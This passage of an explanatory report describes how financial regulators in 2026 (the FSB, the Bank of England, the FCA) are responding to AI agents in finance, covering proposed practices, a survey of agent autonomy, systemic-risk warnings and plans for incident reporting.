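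On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI. The news outlet CNA reported that the Board called for tighter safeguards because agents make human oversight harder. By November it had 12 practices, which cover testing and incident handling, among other subjects. The Board can't enforce them, and they are mainly about what each institution should do with its own AI.

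The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looked beyond single institutions in its November assessment, warning that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each one works as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee thought the most important financial functions still made limited use of such agents, and it wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. This approach is more cautious than requiring a kill switch now, and it depends on regulators noticing in time how much authority firms have handed over to agents.

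Limiting simultaneous change may be difficult, since adoption is moving quickly. In April, the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) said the evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted more advanced forms of AI. In an October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46 percent of the 105 firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that these responses don't represent the whole sector.

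The Financial Conduct Authority plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, though it is not yet asking for new powers over AI. Reports of the same problem from many firms in the same week could reveal a bad update. Firms would not report a shift too small for any one of them to notice, so regulators would also need to look for such shifts in the combined orders of many firms.
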